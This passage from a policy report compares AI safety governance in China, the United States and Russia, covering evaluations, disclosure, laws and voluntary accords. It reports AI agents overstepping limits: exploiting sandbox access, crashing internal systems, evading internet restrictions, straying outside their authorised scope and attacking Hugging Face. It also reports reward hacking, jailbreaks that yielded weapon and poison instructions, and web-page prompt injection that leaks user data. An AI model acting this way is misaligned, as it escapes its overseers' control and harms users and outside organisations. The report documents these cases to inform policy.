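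The laboratory's 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, adds 17 more complex scenarios to PACEbench and proposes countermeasures for each risk it covers. Its most striking result is that when only 1 to 5 per cent of the training data was contaminated, models became dishonest in unrelated areas too. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone who adapts one with carelessly chosen data might unintentionally make it less honest. The researchers also studied agents that expand their own memory and tools, and agents that operate in online communities.

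Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed and can influence official standards through its director, Zhou Bowen, who has chaired a new TC260 working group on AI safety since March 2026. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, CNCERT (the national cybersecurity emergency team), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published days later include agents, companion chatbots, data security and safety guardrails, but no test for dangerous capabilities.

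### CAICT's tests of coding models and agents

CAICT's best-documented evaluation covers 15 open-source models that write code. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four came from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT released ratings in July 2025 and full results that November. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", its best rating. By CAICT's standard, the 11 models rated medium or high risk lacked adequate safeguards.

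The testers looked for faulty code as well as misuse. People without expertise who described an attack in ordinary language got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused more advanced jailbreaks less than 40 per cent of the time. When testers asked them to make existing code malicious, the models resisted in 53.7 per cent of cases. The tests included no American models, so there is no basis in them for judging whether Chinese coding models are worse than American ones. But CAICT, a state institute, tested Chinese companies' flagship model families and published an unflattering result, which is strong evidence that it regards cyber misuse as a present danger.

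In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Jeffrey Ding admits that he had missed these tests when he concluded that CAICT's benchmark was narrowing towards hallucination. He also noted that CAICT kept most of its results anonymous. For example, it reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced 200 per cent more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it, but did not name the model. DeepSeek's R1 is an exception. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group extended the censors' old concern with sensitive material to R1's reasoning, the text it generates before its final answer. They found such material in 6 per cent of the reasoning and called this a "new type of content security risk".

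CAICT expanded its benchmark in February 2026 with version 2.0, which adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, as well as tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. The first results that year covered agents that run on users' own devices. They rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, according to AI Safety in China. A plausible explanation is that developers had spent years training models to avoid words the regulator forbids, and much less time training them to refuse unsafe actions.

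Companies volunteer for CAICT's tests. In 2026 they could register for a round in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publish results. The listed tests included ones for coding models, smartphones and agents, but they covered only part of what version 2.0 covers. CAICT had not said when it would test for the full range of frontier risks.

### Who pays for the testing

| Evaluator | Who runs or backs it | What outsiders cannot check |
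|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | A research group in Beijing and Singapore | How models behave inside companies before release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed | Whether any developer applies its yellow and red lines |
| CAICT | The industry ministry, with help from an industry alliance | Which model received most of the results, and how companies that stayed away would have done |

The anonymity is easier to understand given that CAICT needs companies to register, and a company that expects public embarrassment can decline.

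Independently funded evaluators could be blunter, but China has few of them. Independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (2026), which attributes this more to the rules on philanthropy than to a lack of interest or wealth. China has 539 billionaires, but under a 2016 law charities must register, accept government supervision and work under the Party's leadership. Rich donors therefore tend to fund schools and hospitals, leaving the state to lead on AI safety. Some companies sell safety testing, which gives them a reason to keep their customers happy.

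Researchers are nevertheless publishing more technical papers. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that. It included only papers with a substantial Chinese contribution that dealt with large models or scientific AI models, so the total left out much safety research on smaller systems. Alignment was the most popular subject, and few papers tried to explain how frontier models work inside. Eleven research groups, mostly at universities, wrote a large share of the papers. Concordia AI published a new edition in July 2026, and ChinaTalk wrote that October that technical safety research was still growing.

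The count is evidence of skill and interest among researchers. It is little evidence of what companies do with the findings, because a professor's paper on jailbreaking does not oblige the developer of a model that fails to do anything about it.

### What developers disclose

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (2026). It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had results by launch day. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattack, biology and loss of control.

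The 3.6 per cent figure somewhat understates disclosure for the models people use most. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis counted a result only for the exact model tested. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published tests of the largest, the other seven counted as undisclosed. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name and divide their releases differently. It also gave no figure for American developers. The counting method is less likely to explain the finding about dangerous capabilities, which concerns only the most advanced models.

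Companies may test more than they publish. DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and has testers attack its models. But when it released V3.2 in December 2025, the documentation did not mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had skipped the tests or withheld the results. The article said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. Doing the same with a stronger model would be riskier, because the company cannot recall weights once it has released them.

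DeepSeek has also reported, in a technical paper, that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company said that a separate "risk control system" fixes this. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* (2025) describes how staff at China Media Project then used a simple jailbreak on DeepSeek's website to obtain instructions for drugs, poisons and explosives within minutes. The same jailbreak also worked on Alibaba's Qwen chatbot, while OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after a single attempt. These were informal tests by critics, but the results agree with DeepSeek's own figures. Even a perfect filter on the website would not protect people from someone who downloads the model and runs it at home.

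Outside experts graded American and Chinese companies on the same scale for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, the American group behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. No company got above the C range. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received D grades, with Alibaba lowest at D-minus, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Every company did very badly on plans for controlling superintelligence. The experts gave the Chinese companies credit for legal duties on labelling and incident reporting that American companies lacked.

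An index like this largely measures what companies publish, so a careful but secretive developer would get a poor grade. American companies also benefit from disclosure standards they helped create. But the reviewers considered more than public relations, and they complained that external reviews were "far from independent" across the industry.

### Promises and thresholds

None of the three Chinese companies in the index had a public frontier safety policy in December 2025, though Z.ai told the index's reviewers that it was working on a plan for existential risk. METR, an American group that evaluates models, lists twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most are American, and the others include Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, but none are Chinese.

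Chinese companies more often make commitments jointly. In early February 2026, thirteen of them signed commitments on agent safety organised by the AI Industry Alliance, which helps CAICT recruit companies for its tests. Joint commitments can spread good practice quickly, but they are weaker than a company's own policy with thresholds, because a signatory can say it takes agent safety seriously without having decided which test result would delay a product. No Chinese signatory of the 2024 Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, which is a reason to wait for proof that companies are keeping the new ones.

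Some developers began to act more cautiously in the second half of 2026. AI Safety in China reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance had created a safety department and Kimi had curbed cyber offence. A staged release is close to what Shanghai AI Laboratory recommends for a model in its yellow zone. But without a published policy, outsiders cannot know whether a test result prompted Z.ai's decision, or whether the company would do the same if a competitor were about to launch.

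Z.ai's experience also shows how much openness depends on the state. The company kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and said they were all already public. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (2026), it later took the list down and announced that it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. There are good reasons to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but Z.ai ended up disclosing less than it wanted to.

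Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but neither the companies nor the authorities have to tell the public. Colville searched developers' technical papers for accounts of accidents. He found reports of agents exploiting network access that their sandboxes already allowed, and of some crashing a company's internal systems. No paper described an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming an outside organisation. Perhaps no such incident has happened, but it would be surprising if only American agents had caused trouble outside the laboratory. Reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, affects all the models, and it helped cause OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June that developers cannot simply patch it away.

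China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside tests, The Tribune reported. It has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea that Anthropic supports. China's approach could work for products on sale, but outside testers see a model late, and perhaps see only the version the company chooses to submit.

### How agencies responded to OpenClaw

Chinese agencies can move quickly when a new kind of AI spreads among ordinary users. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers or rented cloud servers, became very popular in China in early 2026. Once installed, it can read files there, browse the web and run programs.

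On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March CNCERT warned that attackers could hide instructions in a web page that made the agent leak its owner's data, and that some plug-ins were malicious. Even without an attacker, the agent could misunderstand what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the animal in OpenClaw's logo, and warned that the agent could spread misinformation. The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on the CNCERT warning over 100,000 times.

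Each agency focused on the dangers it already handled. The engineers looked for software flaws, and the security ministry warned about false information. None of the warnings was about an agent resisting its owner's control. But together they gave users practical advice on a new technology within about seven weeks of the first alert.

More formal measures followed. CNCERT wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a practice guide that covers an agent from installation to removal. The AI Industry Alliance began testing the cloud companies that host OpenClaw. This is sensible because those companies are easier to supervise than thousands of people who download free software. Researchers at CAICT and two universities found a flaw and supplied a fix. TC260 then published a 90-page study of agent risks, according to AI Safety in China's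 *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

TC260 was already working on agent standards before OpenClaw became popular, and companies signed their joint commitments in the same month as the first warning. The episode probably sped up this work more than it changed its direction. It also succeeded under favourable conditions, since anyone could install the software, reproduce its faults and complain about them online. An unreleased model that misbehaves inside a developer's own network would have no public users to report the problem.

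## How American policy treats AI safety

Since January 2025 the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements with AI developers, and most of the binding duties on frontier AI come from a few states. California, for example, requires the largest developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only inside the company. Neither Chinese rules nor American federal law covers models at that stage. How the United States compares with China therefore depends a good deal on whether one looks at federal policy or state law.

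### Federal policy from Biden to the AI Action Plan

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that created the first federal reporting duty for frontier models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time, had to tell the government how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. The order listed three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This binding order covered loss of control the year before TC260 included it in a voluntary document.

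The Commerce Department also set up the AI Safety Institute, which by July 2024 had published guidance for developers on preventing misuse, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before release. Congress gave the institute up to $10 million that year, much less than the British institute's £50 million.

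Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI continues much of the institute's work, including testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and Lutnick also told it to evaluate foreign models. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. It also counted how often the models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives.

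Trump set out his own policy in the White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), published in July 2025. In his opening statement, he called it a national security imperative to maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But *Winning the Race* also acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommends a research programme, led by the military's research agency DARPA, on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. It also recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for "novel national security risks" such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

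The plan gives a practical reason for research on control. The armed forces cannot rely on a model where lives are at stake if nobody can predict what it will do. This is close to Xi Jinping's pairing of development and security, since in both cases safety is supposed to allow faster adoption. The plan doesn't discuss a model that escapes its developer, although the research it proposes would help against one.

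### The June 2026 order on frontier models

A year later Trump addressed frontier models directly in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026). He told officials to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

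Developers do not have to take part. Trump stated that nothing in this section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The designation depends only on cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that deceives its testers but has mediocre hacking ability. It also omits biological and chemical weapons, although the Action Plan had named both a year earlier.

Outsiders know little about how the arrangement works. In a letter dated 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to release the voluntary framework and objected to a confidential process (ARI, 2026). Secrecy is reasonable for the tests, because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models for those tasks. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who gets early access.

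### The White House Accord

On 14 September Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, reported. That month he also called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Yet on 29 September he and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

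1. It monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
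4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and oversees repairs.

The first layer goes further than the June order because it covers alignment and models that break into systems on their own. Unlike China's generative AI measures, it also applies during training. But the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They also did not say which result would stop a release.

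The Accord is voluntary. Trump has called it "morally binding", while the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

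Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to agree on deadlines. The companies are to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These promises are firmer than those Chinese companies made jointly on agents in February, because an outsider can check in the new year whether each company has an auditor. It is unclear whether the auditors will find anything, or whether the public will hear of it if they do.

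### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in their communications. The new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). American officials therefore usually mean something different by "super intelligence" than Zeng Yi does.

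In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the group has no statutory authority. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The group commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

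The Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is building a system for developers to alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and without them a company that does not report an incident risks little more than official anger.

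The administration can evidently put pressure on a developer that angers officials, even without an AI safety law. Boak mentions that the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk and that the company faced a temporary ban on one of its more advanced models. A company can't prepare for such pressure as it could for a published test, because it doesn't know in advance what would bring it on.

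### What Trump said in November

Trump softened his tone after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards.

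Ten days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, he said that SI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reported that he rejected any "globalist regulation". In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) had already described American policy as "the rejection of global governance". After Shenzhen he also spoke of joint guardrails with Xi, but gave no specifics.

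These remarks are weak evidence of a change in policy. Trump did not name any safeguard he would accept, and his condition about China could rule out almost all of them. But he had recently called the danger a hoax, and now he said in public that it needed managing, which makes it easier for Congress to send him a bill.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden had used. It places the strictest requirements on those whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

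The legislators defined catastrophic risk quite narrowly, as a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The model might do this by giving expert help with weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A large developer must

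- publish a safety framework with its capability thresholds, tests and safeguards, and follow it;
- explain in the framework how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

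The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company in the top group and far less for the others.

Developers send the incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. James Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar approach for China, in which officials would add advanced AI to an existing disaster management system. California has gone further in one respect, because it legally requires developers to supply the information.

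California law lets each company decide which test results are too dangerous. The company can later raise the limit if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, but it cannot lawfully publish a strict policy and ignore it. Loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. A company might therefore not have to report an agent that broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked another company's servers without hurting anyone. China's reporting rules might likewise not cover an escape that did no damage.

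New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban. Illinois has joined the two states with SB 315.

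### The fight over federal preemption

The administration and some members of Congress want a national standard that would override state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

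None of these moves repealed a state law, but pressure from Washington has worked elsewhere. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a law with the same computing threshold as California's and similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the White House called the bill "unfixable" in February, and that it failed in the state senate after passing a House committee without dissent. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

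In the House, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by a Republican and a Democrat, would have barred states from adding new duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that it would not override stricter state laws. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In China, TC260 has so far addressed recursive self-improvement only in its voluntary framework. Trahan's Republican co-author has not backed the changes, and Trump could veto the bill.

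### What developers' own frameworks do

American developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Zhang and colleagues suggested that China borrow from these frontier safety policies. Most set danger levels for help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

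Anthropic applied its policy in May 2025, when its staff could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The company therefore released the model with tighter filters and better protection of its weights against theft. Chinese law does not require developers to test for this risk, set a limit in advance or protect the weights.

The companies can also weaken their own safety policies. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. California's law requires Anthropic to follow its current policy, but the state cannot make it restore the old one.

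### How the 2026 incidents and pauses changed the debate

Loss of control had been a forecast until July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September one of OpenAI's agents got around internet restrictions during training, and the company paused work on its most capable models more broadly, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

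The shelved release is the best American evidence on the fifth question, whether anyone acts on test results. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of how a model behaved, which no Chinese developer is publicly known to have done. But the company ran the tests and judged the results itself, needed no official's agreement, and will decide when to resume.

The heads of the companies then asked for more restraint than the government wanted. Dario Amodei of Anthropic worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers should slow down and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", adding that they needed the government's help with international coordination. Their views weakened the usual objection about China, because these executives compete directly with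 Chinese developers and were still asking for a slower pace. Established companies may support regulation because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply, but that motive doesn't explain why OpenAI would hold back its own model.

### What American experts want

American experts disagree mostly about who should make the rules. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has set out priorities for the Super Intelligence Force that range from self-regulation to the security of open-weight models. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

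At a debate in Washington on 1 December, all three speakers agreed that AI needs more oversight. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, wanted one national standard and warned that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. The privacy advocate Alan Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. The third speaker, Fiefia, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

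### China and the United States on the five questions

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI safety named separately? | Yes, in leaders' speeches, national plans and TC260's framework | Yes, in state laws and the Accord; federal orders treat it mainly as cybersecurity and national security |
| Does it cover risks from the system itself? | In detail in voluntary guidance, barely in binding rules | In California and New York law and in the Accord, but not in the June 2026 order |
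| Does an institution have it as its job? | CnAISDA does mostly diplomacy; CAICT and state-backed laboratories run tests | CAISI tests models on a small budget; the Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority |
| Is there a binding duty? | Yes on content; none to test for dangerous capabilities | Large developers must publish and follow their own safety frameworks under state law; no comparable federal duty |
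| Are tests run and acted on? | Content tests can block a launch; tests for other dangers are voluntary | Developers run tests and have delayed releases by choice; no AI safety law makes a release depend on the result |

Under the state laws, a developer can be fined for breaking its own safety policy. California's law also covers models that evade their developer's control, a danger that no binding Chinese rule covers as directly. The common summary that China regulates content while America leaves safety to companies fits the Chinese tests with pass rates and the White House Accord fairly well, but it leaves out these state laws.

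Tests for dangerous capabilities are voluntary in China, although the summary also suggests that the country has taken frontier safety out of companies' hands. China leaves more to companies on testing than California does.

American officials also care about what AI models produce. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and he had already signed a law against sexual deepfakes. But the neutrality order is much weaker than the Chinese rules, because an American company can ignore it if it doesn't want government customers, while a Chinese company cannot launch a chatbot that fails the political questions.

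China checks general chatbots before the public can use them, and the United States does not, so Trump's claim that "China has no guardrails", quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, is wrong. It would be more accurate to say that China has few binding rules on a model's capabilities, as opposed to its output. But the CAC could fairly quickly add a test for dangerous capabilities to its compulsory filing. American developers have more experience with such tests, but Congress or a state would have to pass a new law before a bad result could keep a model off the market.

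## How Russian policy treats AI safety

Russian, like Chinese, has one word for both safety and security, *bezopasnost* (безопасность). Russia's first AI law, passed in July 2026, applies the word to both state security and road safety in a list of uses that may get special rules, according to the Moskva news agency's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026).

Russian officials nevertheless worry most that foreigners control the AI on which Russians depend. Most of what they propose in the name of safety is meant to produce sovereign models, built and controlled inside Russia so that no foreign party can alter them or switch them off. Loss of control in the sense that worries Zeng Yi comes up occasionally, and it appeared in a Russian document surprisingly early.

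### The 2019 strategy and the ethics code

Vladimir Putin approved the National AI Strategy on 10 October 2019, in Decree No. 490. Its stated purpose was to speed up AI development, support research and widen access to data and computing power. One of its principles, safety, ruled out using AI to harm people deliberately and called for reducing the risk of other bad consequences. The strategy also said that creating "strong" AI, which could think and solve varied problems as a person does, might do harm as well as good. It attributed the possible harm to social and technological upheaval and did not describe a system that resists its operators.

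The AI ethics code of October 2021, which Russia's largest technology companies signed, went further. Its section on recursive self-improvement calls on developers to work together to find out how strong AI might be built and to prevent the threats it could pose. The code also says the state should control the use of such technology. China's TC260 did not address recursive self-improvement until 2026.

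However, the code has little force. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the code's principles as non-binding and limited to civilian development. They make people responsible for whatever an AI system does, and place the interests of AI development above those of competition. The clauses under that last principle ask companies to compare their products honestly and to cooperate, but don't ask them to avoid a race to develop AI.

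Putin revised Russia's national AI strategy in February 2024. The new version defines "trusted" AI technologies as ones that meet security standards, treat people fairly, and cannot harm a person or damage the interests of society and the state. A model that misdiagnoses patients would not meet this definition, and a model that contradicts the government's account of the war in Ukraine might not either.

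### How lawmakers softened the AI law

The digital development ministry published a fairly strict draft law on 18 March 2026. Its provisions ranged from labels on AI-generated content to liability for harm, according to CNews's *Власти скорректировали законопроект об ИИ с учетом предложений бизнеса* (2026). Operators of critical infrastructure would have had to use only "trusted" AI. The trade publication Sostav reported that developers would also have had to warn users that manipulating people's behaviour is unacceptable.

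Companies objected that the rules would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20 to 40 per cent, and the government rewrote the bill. RB.ru's *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026) says that the new version left out compulsory labels and requirements for data centres. Officials also dropped the idea of banning foreign models. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the revised bill on 8 July, and Putin signed it later that month as Federal Law No. 243-FZ.

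The law applies to "large foundation models", which it defines as general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A model of that size can run on a phone, and the law covers almost every language model in commercial use, unlike California's, which covers only a few of the largest. Lawmakers also included the ability to improve its own functions in their definition of AI, presenting it as an ordinary feature of the technology without warning about it.

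The law's principles include human rights, respect for free will, technological independence, "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" and *bezopasnost*, according to the ministry's summary of the bill in CNews. The list does not include strong AI. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw the bill, said it would protect citizens from AI threats, giving deepfakes as an example and mentioning fraud, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. Labeling AI-generated sound and video remains voluntary for users, but platforms with more than 500,000 daily visitors must provide a way to do it. China made such labels compulsory in 2025.

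Neither the Duma's notice nor the fuller account in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальные чтения* (2026) mentions any duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) says the law is not comprehensive. The law lets the government set requirements for preventing risks in particular industries, so a ministry that feared autonomous agents in the power grid could act without a new law, though it would first have to decide what to test for. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called the law a framework that lawmakers would have to revisit before the end of the year.

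A working group of the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, drafted a more safety-minded alternative to the government's AI bill. *Ten Ideas for a Draft Law on Safe Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2026) describes this draft, which covered the "safe use" of AI systems and included a right to refuse the use of AI. Parliament instead passed the government's bill, which has "support for development" in its title.

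### How a model becomes sovereign

The law gives privileges to two kinds of model, sovereign and national. A sovereign model must be developed at every stage by a Russian company and run by that company only on infrastructure in Russia. A national model may include foreign open-source components if the Russian developer decides its main characteristics. Both must comply with Russian law and traditional values, and their developers receive state support and access to government data.

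On 27 November 2026 the digital ministry published draft rules for granting this status (Interfax, *Разработаны правила развития ИИ в России*, 2026). The rules are due to take effect on 1 March 2027.

1. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences examines the model for compliance with the law and with Russia's "cultural context".
2. The developer applies to the ministry, which checks the papers.
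3. The ministry asks the security agencies to agree.
4. A government commission on digital development decides.
5. If it approves, the ministry enters the model in a register, which is supposed to be public.

The Russian review resembles the filing for Chinese chatbots, but a company that fails it only loses privileges and can still sell its product. The government may reserve certain uses for approved models, though it needs the central bank's agreement to do so in banking. Systems already running on other models are exempt until September 2032 if they keep their data in Russia.

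The choice of laboratory is more promising than the list of things it will look for. The Institute for System Programming specialises in finding software flaws and belongs to a Russian research consortium on AI security formed in 2024. Its engineers could probably test whether an agent gets around its permissions, but the ministry's summary mentions only the law and culture.

Putin created a commission in February 2026 to coordinate the spread of AI through the economy, social services and government, according to Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года*. In April he met officials and technology companies at the Kremlin and asked for domestic models that do not depend on foreign code at any stage of development. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) says the meeting also linked AI to national defence. None of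 these steps created a Russian counterpart to CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Putin at AI Journey

Putin gave his fullest account of AI on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, a yearly conference held by Sber, a state-controlled bank and one of Russia's two main developers of language models. He began by revising his best-known remark about AI.

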